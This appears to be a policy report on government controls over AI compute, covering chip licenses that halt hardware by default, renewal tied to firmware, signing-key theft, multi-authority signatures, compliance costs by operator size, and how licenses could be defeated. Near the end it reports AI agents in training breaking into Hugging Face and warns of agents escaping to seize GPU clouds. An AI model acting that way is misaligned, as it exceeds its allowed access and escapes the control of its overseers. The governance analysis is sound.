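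The proposed AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026 would give the US government a similar power over AI models. The Department of Homeland Security could order a developer to slow down or shut off a model, with fines of up to $20 million a day, according to *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026). The bill covers models that cost at least $100 million to train. Developers would have to build the shutdown switch, according to *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026). Larkfield would not have to build one for models its customers developed, and the bill does not concern outdated software.

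### Appeals

American law already protects license holders in two ways. The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires an agency to give written notice and a chance to comply before it suspends a license, unless the violation was willful or public safety requires faster action. A license for a continuing activity also stays valid while the agency considers a renewal application filed on time.

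Export controls are largely exempt from that act. An exporter that BIS turns down can appeal within the Commerce Department but has little access to the courts. A cluster license created by an ordinary law would therefore give Larkfield much stronger rights than the same conditions attached to an export license.

Chip licenses make the timing of an appeal more important. If Larkfield contests a fine, it can keep operating until a court decides, but a chip will stop when its license runs out, even if an appeal is pending. The law would need to require the regulator to keep renewing chip licenses during an appeal, unless the flaw lets the operator falsify evidence. In that case, the appeal should take only days.

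Many disputes would be technical. For example, a chip with a factory-approved memory repair might fail attestation even though its firmware is current. An engineer who did not make the original decision could review the signed report within three days. Disputes about the law, or about whether a penalty was too harsh, could go to an independent tribunal and then to court.

### How a chip license works

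The table shows the four parts of a chip license in Petrie's 2024 design, with invented values for one of Larkfield's chips:

| Part | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Device identity | 7F3A…C2 | Stops Larkfield from using one license on thousands of chips |
| License number | 42 | Stops the chip from using the same license twice |
| Allowance | 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles | Limits how long the chip can run |
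| Regulator's signature | A long number | Stops Larkfield from writing its own licenses |

The regulator signs the file with its private key. The matching public key is in the chip's firmware, which carries the chipmaker's signature, so Larkfield cannot substitute a key of its own. The chip then follows these steps:

1. It starts up and checks that its firmware is genuine.
2. It looks in its memory for a license with its own identity, a number higher than any it has used, a sensible allowance (not a negative number, for instance) and a valid signature.
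3. If it finds none, it reports an error and refuses to compute.
4. If it finds one, it permanently records the license number and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The meter counts down with each clock cycle. At zero, the chip halts and returns to step 2.

The chip stops by default, without an "off" command from the regulator. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains that the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block any order to stop. If the chip stops by default, the owner has no reason to block messages. This also works without an internet connection, because Larkfield could email a list of chip identities to the regulator and carry the licenses into the building on a storage device.

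Petrie would let chipmakers distribute licenses but not decide who gets them, because a chipmaker might approve a bad customer to avoid the publicity of a refusal.

The chip could also slow down instead of stopping, an option that *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* includes. Ansari cites a RAND proposal in which a chip without a license falls to 1% of its normal performance. Larkfield's chips together would then do the work of 100 chips at normal speed, which is far too little for its large training job but enough to test an update.

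### How long each license has to last

Petrie's example license of 10<sup>15</sup> cycles lasts 6.8 days on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second. The end date is not exact, because the chip counts cycles instead of days. If Larkfield slowed its chips to 1.2 billion cycles per second, the same license would last 9.6 days, but the chips would do no more work in total.

The chip's memory may rule out weekly licenses. The safest place to record used license numbers is the kind of fuse memory that rollback protection uses, which may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each license uses up one bit, the number of bits determines how long each license must last for the chip to work for five years:

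| Licenses the chip can record | Minimum duration of each | Allowance in cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 46 days | 6.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| 100 | 18 days | 2.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| 261 | 7 days | 1.0 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| 1,826 | 1 day | 1.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> |

If each chip can record 100 licenses, a chip could keep running for up to 18 days after the regulator stopped renewing them. If Larkfield's chips renewed on different days, about 550 would stop each day. The large training job would fail as soon as it ran out of spare servers, but some small jobs could continue for more than two weeks. A shutdown this slow would not work in an emergency, so the regulator would still need the power to suspend the cluster license.

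Power cuts make the problem worse because they erase a chip's unused allowance. Suppose firmware updates force 20 power cuts in five years, each at a random point in a license. They would waste the equivalent of ten full licenses, so each of the 100 would have to last about 20 days. Larkfield could avoid most of this waste by updating firmware just before its licenses run out.

Operators could also stockpile licenses. If Larkfield had four unused 18-day licenses for each chip, it could keep running for more than two months after a refusal. Petrie proposes that the regulator require a signed report that a chip has used its old licenses before issuing more. Allowing one spare per chip would still be sensible, so that the cluster would not have to wait for the regulator after a power failure.

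Another version of the design avoids the memory limit. The chip creates a random number and accepts only a license that contains it, so an old license is useless and the chip needs no permanent record. The regulator could then make licenses expire as quickly as it liked. However, Larkfield could no longer store licenses in advance, and every chip would need a new one after each restart.

### Renewal that depends on the firmware version

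Renewals give a regulator a regular opportunity to check firmware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests making new licenses depend on evidence that the operator has followed the rules. Scher and Thiergart list reports of a chip's activity or location as possible conditions. A firmware condition would be simpler than either because existing attestation covers most of what it would require.

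*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a security module on each chip that would disable the chip unless it had up-to-date firmware and, where required, a current license. But a chip cannot detect by itself that newer firmware exists, especially on an isolated cluster. An expiring license solves this by making the operator return to someone who knows which firmware versions are current.

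Suppose the regulator requires version 9 of the H100's firmware by day 60, and licenses normally last 18 days. One of Larkfield's chips still has version 8 when its license comes up for renewal on day 50. The regulator sends the chip a random number and receives a signed report of its identity, firmware version and rollback counter. A full license would let the chip run until day 68, past the deadline, so the regulator grants only ten days, or about 1.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. The chip gets a full license if Larkfield installs version 9 and raises the counter on day 58, but it stops on day 60 if Larkfield does nothing.

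Each short license uses up one of the 100 licenses that the chip can record, so a regulator that issued one before every deadline would shorten the chip's life. The regulator could instead accept that some chips will run for a few days past the deadline and fine the operator for those days.

The design should also guarantee that a chip halted for missing an update can still install it. Even without that guarantee, Larkfield could probably install version 9 through the server's management controller, because the license check comes after start-up.

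### Attackers and the signing key

NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025) argues that a built-in way to disable chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It compares the idea to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 NSA project that offered strong encryption but kept a way in for the government. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and users trusted the technology less because it had a government back door.

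The comparison fits only partly. The Clipper Chip was meant to give officials access to private messages, while a chip license reveals nothing about a customer's data. The design also has no message that an attacker could send to halt chips. But both systems depend on secret keys held by officials, and an attacker could still stop a cluster by preventing renewals. One way would be to take over Larkfield's management controllers, cut the power to erase every chip's allowance, and block the connection to the regulator. Spare licenses stored on each chip would defeat this attack, at least for a while.

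In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) writes that if someone destroyed every copy of the signing key, the chips would stop working permanently once their allowances ran out. Petrie suggests keeping encrypted backups in several places and issuing licenses that last for days so that staff have time to restore the service. If the network failed, licenses could be delivered by satellite or on a storage device.

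A stolen key would mainly help operators who want to evade the system, because they could write unlimited licenses. It could also let an attacker disable chips. A chip rejects any license number lower than the highest it has used, so a forged license with an enormous number would make it reject every genuine one afterward. The chip could prevent this by accepting only the next number in the sequence.

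Replacing a stolen key would be slow in the 2024 design, because the regulator's public key is part of the firmware. Every operator would have to install new firmware and raise the rollback counter so that the old key could not be restored. In the 2025 hardware design, the key is wired into the circuit and nobody can change it. Petrie therefore suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage from one theft.

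The chipmaker's own signing key needs equal protection. Anyone who had it could sign firmware that skips the license check.

### Signatures from several authorities

Requiring more than one signature makes both theft and abuse harder. Petrie's 2024 paper suggests, as an example, that a license could need signatures from two-thirds of the approved regulators. The right number depends on which danger seems worse, as these examples show:

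| Signatures required | Keys a thief must steal | Refusals that would stop renewals | Chance that renewal is unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.03% |
| 4 of 6 | 4 | 3 | 0.002% |
| 6 of 6 | 6 | 1 | 5.9% |

The last column assumes that each authority's system is offline 1% of the time and that the failures are unrelated. Requiring all six signatures gives the best protection against theft, but then any one authority can stop the chips, deliberately or by accident. Requiring two of three signatures is a reasonable choice for a national scheme.

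The signers also have to be independent. Dividing the keys among three agencies would protect against theft, but not against a president to whom all three agency heads answer. A national scheme might include a signer that the government cannot dismiss, such as a court-appointed trustee. An international scheme could divide the keys among governments, but Ansari notes that nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

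### Mistakes and political abuse

The authority that renews licenses can single out one operator, while a technical rule built into every chip generally treats all owners alike. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* classes licenses as a "discretionary" mechanism because an authority can refuse one for reasons the chip cannot detect. This discretion is useful against a smuggler, but it would also let an official punish a company for hosting a political opponent's website.

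Automatic renewal would reduce the danger. The law could require the regulator to renew the license of every chip with an approved firmware version, with no other conditions. The regulator would have to give a written reason for any refusal, and the refusal would go into a log that a court could inspect. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a draft of the Chip Security Act that took a similar approach by prohibiting features that could disable a chip without due process. The draft also postponed any decision on slowing chips down until after a feasibility study.

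Government inaction is a more ordinary risk. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* compares chip licensing to payroll tax, which employers withhold in advance, and fines to the collection of unpaid tax afterward. Acting in advance prevents violations, but it also harms operators when the regulator does nothing. If the licensing office had closed during the 43-day US federal government shutdown in the fall of 2025, every chip with an 18-day license and no spare licenses would have stopped. A regulator would need staff who work through such a shutdown, or a rule that renews licenses automatically during one.

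### China's questions and NVIDIA's answer

Foreign buyers also worry that another country could switch off their chips. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a chip the company designed for the Chinese market. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator was concerned that the chips could be tracked and turned off remotely. The regulator's statement, which TRT World quoted, said American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was "mature". The statement also cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips.

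Some American proposals had gone beyond tracking. Earlier that year, Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster planned a bill to keep chips from starting up unless they were properly licensed under export controls. The version of the Chip Security Act that reached the House in June 2026 does not call for this.

The summons was closer to a notice than a fine, since a summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. NVIDIA replied the same evening that its chips had no back doors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. When it introduced its monitoring software, it repeated that neither NVIDIA nor any "remote actor" could disable its GPUs, according to Mujtaba's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location*.

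NVIDIA compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Much of its criticism is about secret controls, and a chip license would be public. CNAS also argues that controls on chips don't require secret monitoring or insecure back doors. But NVIDIA objects to any permanent control that the user cannot remove, even a public one. A cluster license is more like a car inspection certificate, since a car without one still runs but is illegal to drive.

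NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this dispute. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the company sees back doors and tracking as the same problem, since both could make overseas customers distrust it and cost it sales. But the distrust is reasonable, because a Chinese company could not appeal to an American court in time if Washington stopped renewing its licenses during a trade dispute. Ansari considers this political objection more serious than the technical ones.

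A government could require chip licenses only for clusters in its own country and have exported chips run a separate firmware release without the license check. Attestation could show a foreign buyer that its chips had this release. The buyer would still have to trust that the firmware contained no hidden mechanism with the same effect, and that no later update would add one. The absence of a hidden mechanism is hard to confirm while much of the code is secret.

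### What a government could use now

Notices, deadlines, fines and suspensions need legislation but no new technology. A government could also order Larkfield to cut off a customer, as cloud providers already routinely cut customers off.

Chip licenses need engineering work before they can be used. In 2024, Petrie roughly estimated that a firmware prototype would take three months and a sturdier version six. He thought the job would be easier than building the limits on cryptocurrency mining that NVIDIA put on some gaming GPUs in 2021, because a chip license does not have to recognize what kind of work the chip is doing. A mistake can undo such limits. NVIDIA soon released a test driver that accidentally removed the limit from one model. A closer commercial precedent is Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy a license to unlock certain features of Intel's processors.

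A version implemented in firmware would stop a careless operator or an ordinary thief but might not stop a skilled attacker. An attacker can disturb a chip's power supply at the moment the chip checks a signature, so that the chip accepts altered firmware. Petrie and Aarne call this the most common physical attack on secure boot, though it would be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. It is also unclear whether the H100 has enough spare memory to record used licenses.

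Petrie's 2025 design would be much harder to defeat. It spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling a simple but essential function and needing its own license. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of a chip like the H100. The blocks would also create new ways for a working chip to fail. At each license renewal, a chip would send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers, and the operator of an isolated cluster might fear that stolen data was hidden in those numbers.

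CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to build sufficiently secure hardware. Larkfield could not add that hardware to its H100s, so a regulator could use it only on chips that Larkfield bought later.

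## Large, medium-sized and small operators

Larkfield can spread the cost of updates, reports and appeals over 10,000 chips. A university with 500 chips would have many of the same tasks and far fewer people to do them, while Google would have to do them for millions of chips. No government licenses clusters yet, so none has decided how much to require of operators of each size. Regulators of defense suppliers and telephone networks have already decided this for their industries, and their rules are in force.

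### Who owns the chips

Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry. To compare different chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, so a chip that performs twice as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 counts as two. Google has about 5 million, a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). CoreWeave, the largest specialist GPU cloud, has about 852,000, and xAI, an AI developer that is now part of SpaceX, had about 550,000, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. These estimates imply the following shares:

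| Owner | Share of the world's AI computing power, end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Google | 25% |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 46% |
| Chinese companies, not counting smuggled chips | 5% |
| CoreWeave | 4% |
| xAI | 3% |
| Everyone else | 17% |

"Everyone else" includes dozens of smaller GPU clouds, companies that buy their own chips, research laboratories and national AI projects, but Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives no full breakdown. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* counts 185 government-backed AI projects, 59% of which build infrastructure such as data centers. But according to Epoch AI, companies rather than governments seem to own most of the chips in such projects.

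*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that industry's share doubled from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public sector's fell below 20%. The true public share is probably well below 20%, because public bodies outside China must share the last row of the table with all the smaller clouds. Governments usually publish exact chip counts, as Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) points out, whereas outsiders have to estimate private fleets.

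Some companies outside the technology industry also run large clusters. The State of AI Report's *Compute Index* lists 4,032 recent NVIDIA chips at the trading firm Jane Street and 2,176 at the drug company Roche. The largest public system in operation on the index, JUPITER in Germany, has 23,536, more than twice as many as Larkfield.

### What each threshold would cover

Google's share implies a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. The seven American companies in the table each have more than 500,000, and together they hold about 78%. Nobody has counted all the other owners, but they share the remaining 22%, or about 4.4 million H100-equivalents, so at most 44 of them could have 100,000 or more.

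| Threshold per operator, in H100-equivalents | Most operators it could cover worldwide | Share of computing power covered |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 15 | At least 78% |
| 100,000 | About 50 | At least 78% |
| 10,000 | About 450 | At least 78% |
| 1,000 | About 4,400 | At least 78% |

The actual numbers of operators must be much lower, because the limits assume that every smaller owner is exactly at the threshold. SemiAnalysis, an analyst firm that rates GPU clouds, was tracking 209 of them in November 2025 (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025, *ClusterMAX™ 2.0*). A threshold of 1,000 might cover several hundred operators worldwide, including companies and research centers with their own clusters. Lowering the threshold from 500,000 to 1,000 would therefore bring at most another 22 percentage points of computing power under the rules, but would multiply the number of license holders by perhaps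 fifty.

These figures describe owners, but a license would apply to operators. They also go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI, xAI's Colossus 2 data center alone now has about 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, almost three times what the company owned in total at the end of 2025.

Near the lowest threshold, who needs a license depends on whether the rule counts chips or weights them by speed. The University of Illinois has 440 A100 chips, from the generation before the H100, and 608 chips of the H100's generation. The drug company Eli Lilly has 1,016 of the newer B300 chips. A threshold of 1,000 chips would cover both. But an A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, and a B300 is more than twice as fast, so the university has about 750 H100-equivalents and Eli Lilly about 2,300. A threshold of 1,000 H100-equivalents would cover only Eli Lilly.

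### What compliance demands of each group

Individual operators differ, but their usual strengths and weaknesses are roughly these:

| What compliance needs | Largest companies | GPU clouds the size of Larkfield | Small companies and research centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security staff | Specialist teams, day and night | A small team | One or two engineers with other duties |
| Spare servers | Thousands | Dozens or hundreds | Few or none |
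| Control over firmware | Full control over chips they design | Depends on the chipmaker, and sometimes on customers | Depends on the chipmaker |
| Bargaining power with suppliers | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
| Hardware | Many models from several makers | Mostly recent NVIDIA chips | Often older chips |

The five largest cloud companies account for roughly half of NVIDIA's data-center revenue, and they pay about 5–10% less for servers than smaller clouds do, according to Epoch AI. If an update crashed their machines, NVIDIA would have a strong reason to fix it quickly, while a university with 63 servers might have to wait. Google depends even less on NVIDIA, because chips it designs provide almost 4 million of its 5 million H100-equivalents and it can write their firmware itself.

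A medium-sized cloud company may need its biggest customers' help to update the servers they rent. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports that leading AI developers rent whole servers and generally give the cloud company only read-only access to them. This is sensible protection against a careless or dishonest operator. But if such a developer rented 4,000 of Larkfield's chips, Larkfield could be legally responsible for updates that it could install only with the developer's help. The license rules would have to give the operator a right to install urgent fixes, or make the customer share responsibility.

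Small operators are short of staff even when they have expensive equipment. Many companies that develop AI models spend about ten times as much on GPUs as on employees (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026, *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?*). Updating servers in batches also takes a larger share of a small operator's capacity offline. A batch of 25 servers is 2% of Larkfield's fleet but 40% of a 63-server cluster. However, a small operator can shut down for a night and update the whole cluster at once. Stopping 500 chips for eight hours costs about $8,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

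Research centers tend to keep their chips longer. Universities, national laboratories and other public bodies run about 59% of the A100s in the *Compute Index* but only about 13% of the H100-generation chips. A100s lack attestation, so a regulator could not rely on it at many research clusters.

### How well GPU clouds patch now

The most detailed public evidence comes from SemiAnalysis, which tested 32 clusters at 25 GPU clouds between April and July 2026. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt found that only "a handful" of these companies had an automatic system for following security notices. The others mostly patched on a fixed schedule, once a month or less often. A monthly schedule would regularly miss both the three-day and the 14-day deadlines that CISA sets for federal agencies.

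One company's cluster management software was more than two years old. Combined with poor network settings, this would have let one customer take control of another's machines. The company fixed the problem after several months of reminders, mainly by installing a current version. Another provider had set up its monitoring system so badly that the testers could see data about every other customer, including banks and a national intelligence agency. A rule on software versions would have helped in the first case but not the second, because the second problem came from incorrect settings.

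Large companies did not always do better. Microsoft's Azure passed several checks, but both environments that SemiAnalysis tested had an NVIDIA driver older than the recommended minimum. In the firm's 2025 ratings, CoreWeave was the only company in the top tier, while Google and Amazon were in the third, below several much smaller clouds. Those ratings also cover price, speed and support, so they are only a rough guide to security.

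The sample also has weaknesses. The companies knew that SemiAnalysis was testing them, and in 2025 some patched critical flaws only after it contacted them, so ordinary customers may have had less secure clusters than the testers did. Some customers may instead have had more secure ones, since one provider blamed a missing network protection on its rush to get the test machines ready. SemiAnalysis also sells research about this industry and benefits when buyers worry about choosing the right cloud. Its findings are specific enough to take seriously, but they do not show what share of all GPU clouds is insecure.

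A flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which lets containers use AI chips, suggests how long old versions stay in use. In July 2025, days after NVIDIA released the fix, the security company that had found the flaw, Wiz, estimated that 37% of cloud environments contained a vulnerable version. Because the estimate came so soon after the fix, it shows how widespread the software was rather than how slowly people patched it. The SemiAnalysis tests found the same flaw at several providers at least nine months later, though in those cases a virtual machine still separated the attacker from the server.

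### The largest are hard to suspend, the smallest hard to reach

An inspector could walk through Larkfield's data center in a day. The largest companies have many sites, which can be much larger. In September 2026 the database described in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, so inspectors who visited them all would have missed more than half. The database has since grown to 99 sites with an average capacity of about 160 megawatts, a dozen times Larkfield's. Searching a site that size for unregistered chips would take far longer than a day.

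Suspending one of these companies would also hurt people who were not involved in the violation. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, and both rented nearly all of them, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI's products alone have around a billion users. A threat to suspend Microsoft's or Amazon's whole license would be hard to believe. A threat to fine the company for each outdated chip, or to suspend one building, would be more credible.

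Suspending a 500-chip operator would cost it about $24,000 a day and affect few people, but they might not find computing capacity elsewhere. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) reports that GPU supply had "gone to zero" by September 2026.

The harder task with small operators is inspecting them all. Suppose a country had 300, and two inspectors spent two days a year at each. The visits would take 1,200 working days a year, the work of about six full-time inspectors. A government could afford that, but few people have the necessary skills, and GPU clouds would also be trying to hire them.

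### How defense suppliers and telephone companies are graded

The US Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) sets duties according to the information a supplier handles. The department began adding it to contracts in November 2025 and is phasing it in over three years. Suppliers that handle only routine contract information are at Level 1 and assess themselves against 15 basic requirements every year. Level 2 covers sensitive but unclassified information and has 110 requirements. Most suppliers at this level need an outside assessment every three years. Level 3 adds 24 requirements for work on the most critical programs, and government assessors check compliance.

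The department expected the program to cover about 221,000 companies. It put about 63% of them at Level 1, 37% at Level 2 and fewer than 1% at Level 3. When it published the rule in 2024, it estimated these costs:

| Requirement | Small company | Larger company |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 self-assessment, each year | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| Level 2 self-assessment, per three years | $37,000 | $49,000 |
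| Level 2 outside assessment, per three years | $105,000 | $118,000 |
| Level 3 security measures | $2.7 million, then $490,000 a year | $21.1 million, then $4.1 million a year |

The figures for Levels 1 and 2 leave out the cost of the security measures themselves because earlier contracts already required them. A company that had ignored those contracts would pay much more.

A larger company pays only about 12% more than a small one for an outside assessment at Level 2, but nearly eight times as much for the extra security at Level 3. Because proving compliance costs about the same whatever a company's size, while protection costs more as the company grows, audits and paperwork are likely to be a bigger concern for small cluster operators than the updates.

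Britain grades its telephone and internet companies by turnover instead. The code of practice for its 2022 telecoms security regulations puts companies with relevant turnover of at least £1 billion in tier 1, those with at least £50 million in tier 2, and smaller ones in tier 3. The code gave tier 1 until March 2024 to complete the simplest measures and tier 2 until March 2025. Tier 3 companies must obey the law but need not follow the code's detailed measures, and the regulations exempt the smallest companies.

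The British regulations also let a company take longer than 14 days to install a patch if the risk allows, but someone sufficiently senior has to make that decision and record it in writing. This rule would suit a small cluster operator fairly well, because it adds paperwork only when the operator is late.

At $2 per chip-hour, a fully used 500-chip cluster would earn about $8.8 million a year and be in tier 3. Larkfield, at $175 million, would be in tier 2, and an operator with 500,000 chips would earn $8.8 billion and be in tier 1. Turnover is a reasonable measure for telephone networks, because a failure at a bigger one cuts off more people. It is a poor measure of the danger from theft, which CMMC's approach fits better, because a stolen AI model does the same harm whether it came from a cluster of 500 chips or 500,000.

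### The cost for 500, 10,000 and 500,000 chips

No government has published a cost estimate for cluster licenses, so the following example relies on assumed figures. A small or medium-sized operator has these fixed costs each year:

- $200,000 for a security engineer
- $35,000 for outside assessments, a third of CMMC's three-year figure for a small company
- $65,000 for legal work, record keeping and software to collect reports

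Each chip adds $30 a year. Most of that is four updates that each take the chip out of service for three hours, which costs $24, and the other $6 covers failed checks and repairs. For an operator with *N* chips, the annual cost per chip is therefore:

> $300,000 / *N* + $30

The largest operator needs more than one engineer, so the example gives it fixed costs of $5 million.

| Chips | Fixed cost | Cost that rises with chips | Total per chip | Share of revenue |
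|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $300,000 | $15,000 | $630 | 3.6% |
| 10,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $60 | 0.3% |
| 500,000 | $5 million | $15 million | $40 | 0.2% |

The smallest operator pays about 16 times as much per chip as the largest. The $590 gap is bigger than the discount the largest companies already get on servers. If hardware costs $25,000 per chip and lasts five years, a 5–10% discount is worth $250 to $500 per chip a year.

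Larkfield pays only $20 more per chip than the giant. By the formula, the cost falls below 1% of revenue at about 2,100 chips, so the burden is heavy mainly for operators with fewer chips. Careful operators would pay less than the table shows, because they already employ someone to install updates.

### Whether licensing would entrench the largest companies

Critics of licensing often argue that it protects big companies from competition. The example supports them for clusters of a few hundred chips but not for one like Larkfield's. The five largest companies increased their share of computing power by eight percentage points in less than two years without licensing, so forces other than licensing favor them. But the number of GPU clouds that SemiAnalysis tracked also rose, from 124 in October 2024 to 209 in November 2025. Better tracking may explain part of the rise, but new companies were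 still entering the market.

Licensing delays could hurt new operators more than the annual cost of compliance. If a new 500-chip operator had to wait 90 days for its license with the chips already installed, it would lose about $2.2 million in revenue, seven times its yearly compliance cost. An established company could keep earning from its existing clusters while it waited. A provisional license that took effect on application would remove most of this disadvantage. But it would also let a bad operator run for months before anyone checked it, so the regulator might require a clean set of attestation reports first.

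Other remedies would reduce the smallest operator's annual bill of $315,000:

| Remedy | Yearly saving | Risk it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certification instead of outside assessment | $35,000 | False or mistaken statements |
| One security engineer shared by five operators | $160,000 | One break-in could expose all five |
| Free reporting and checking software | $45,000 | The same blind spot on every cluster |
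| Longer deadlines | Small | Known flaws stay open longer |
| Full exemption | Up to $315,000 | Nobody checks the cluster |

Sharing an engineer, self-certifying and using free software would together cut the bill to $75,000, or $150 per chip. That is about 0.9% of revenue, still a larger share than Larkfield pays but unlikely to determine which operators stay in business.

Self-certification has a poor record when nobody checks it. The Defense Department introduced outside assessments after audits found that some contractors had not put required protections in place. Signed reports from the chips would make false claims about firmware easier to catch, but a small operator could still falsely declare that its management controllers were isolated. The regulator could visit a random 5% of self-certified operators each year and fine those that had lied.

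Free checking software already exists. SemiAnalysis publishes a program that compares a cluster's software with a list of minimum versions, updated daily, and links to the relevant security notices. The check takes a few minutes but covers only what a customer can see from inside the cluster, so it cannot replace the operator's own records. NVIDIA's monitoring service is also free, but a chipmaker may be reluctant to report a valuable customer.

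Chipmakers could also help small operators by giving them early notice of flaws. NVIDIA has a program through which it tells selected companies about flaws before announcing them publicly, and SemiAnalysis advises GPU clouds to join. If only large operators took part, they would have fixes ready when the time allowed for a fix began, while small ones would only just be learning of the flaw. A regulator could require chipmakers to admit every license holder to these programs, although each additional member makes a leak more likely.

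Longer deadlines are of limited use to small operators, because they more often lack someone who notices a fix and knows how to test it than they lack time to install it. These operators would benefit from extra time to set up a system when the law first applies, as Britain's tier 2 companies did, but an extra month for every urgent patch would mostly help attackers.

Full exemptions leave the largest gaps. An operator could split its fleet to stay under the limit, and a single exempt server could hold a model worth stealing. AI systems may also become attackers. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That September, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, warned that the next agents to escape might take over a GPU cloud "to run more copies". Such agents would look for the weakest security, which they might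 find at an exempt cluster.

Exempting public research centers would have a different flaw, because some of them, such as the one that runs JUPITER, have thousands of chips.

A regulator could limit these risks by exempting small operators only from outside assessments and routine visits. They would still have to register their chips and install urgent fixes. An operator would lose the exemption if it stored a model that cost more than, say, $100 million to train. Larkfield's smaller competitors could avoid most of the paperwork, but a company that kept such a model on 64 chips would have to protect it as carefully as Google does.
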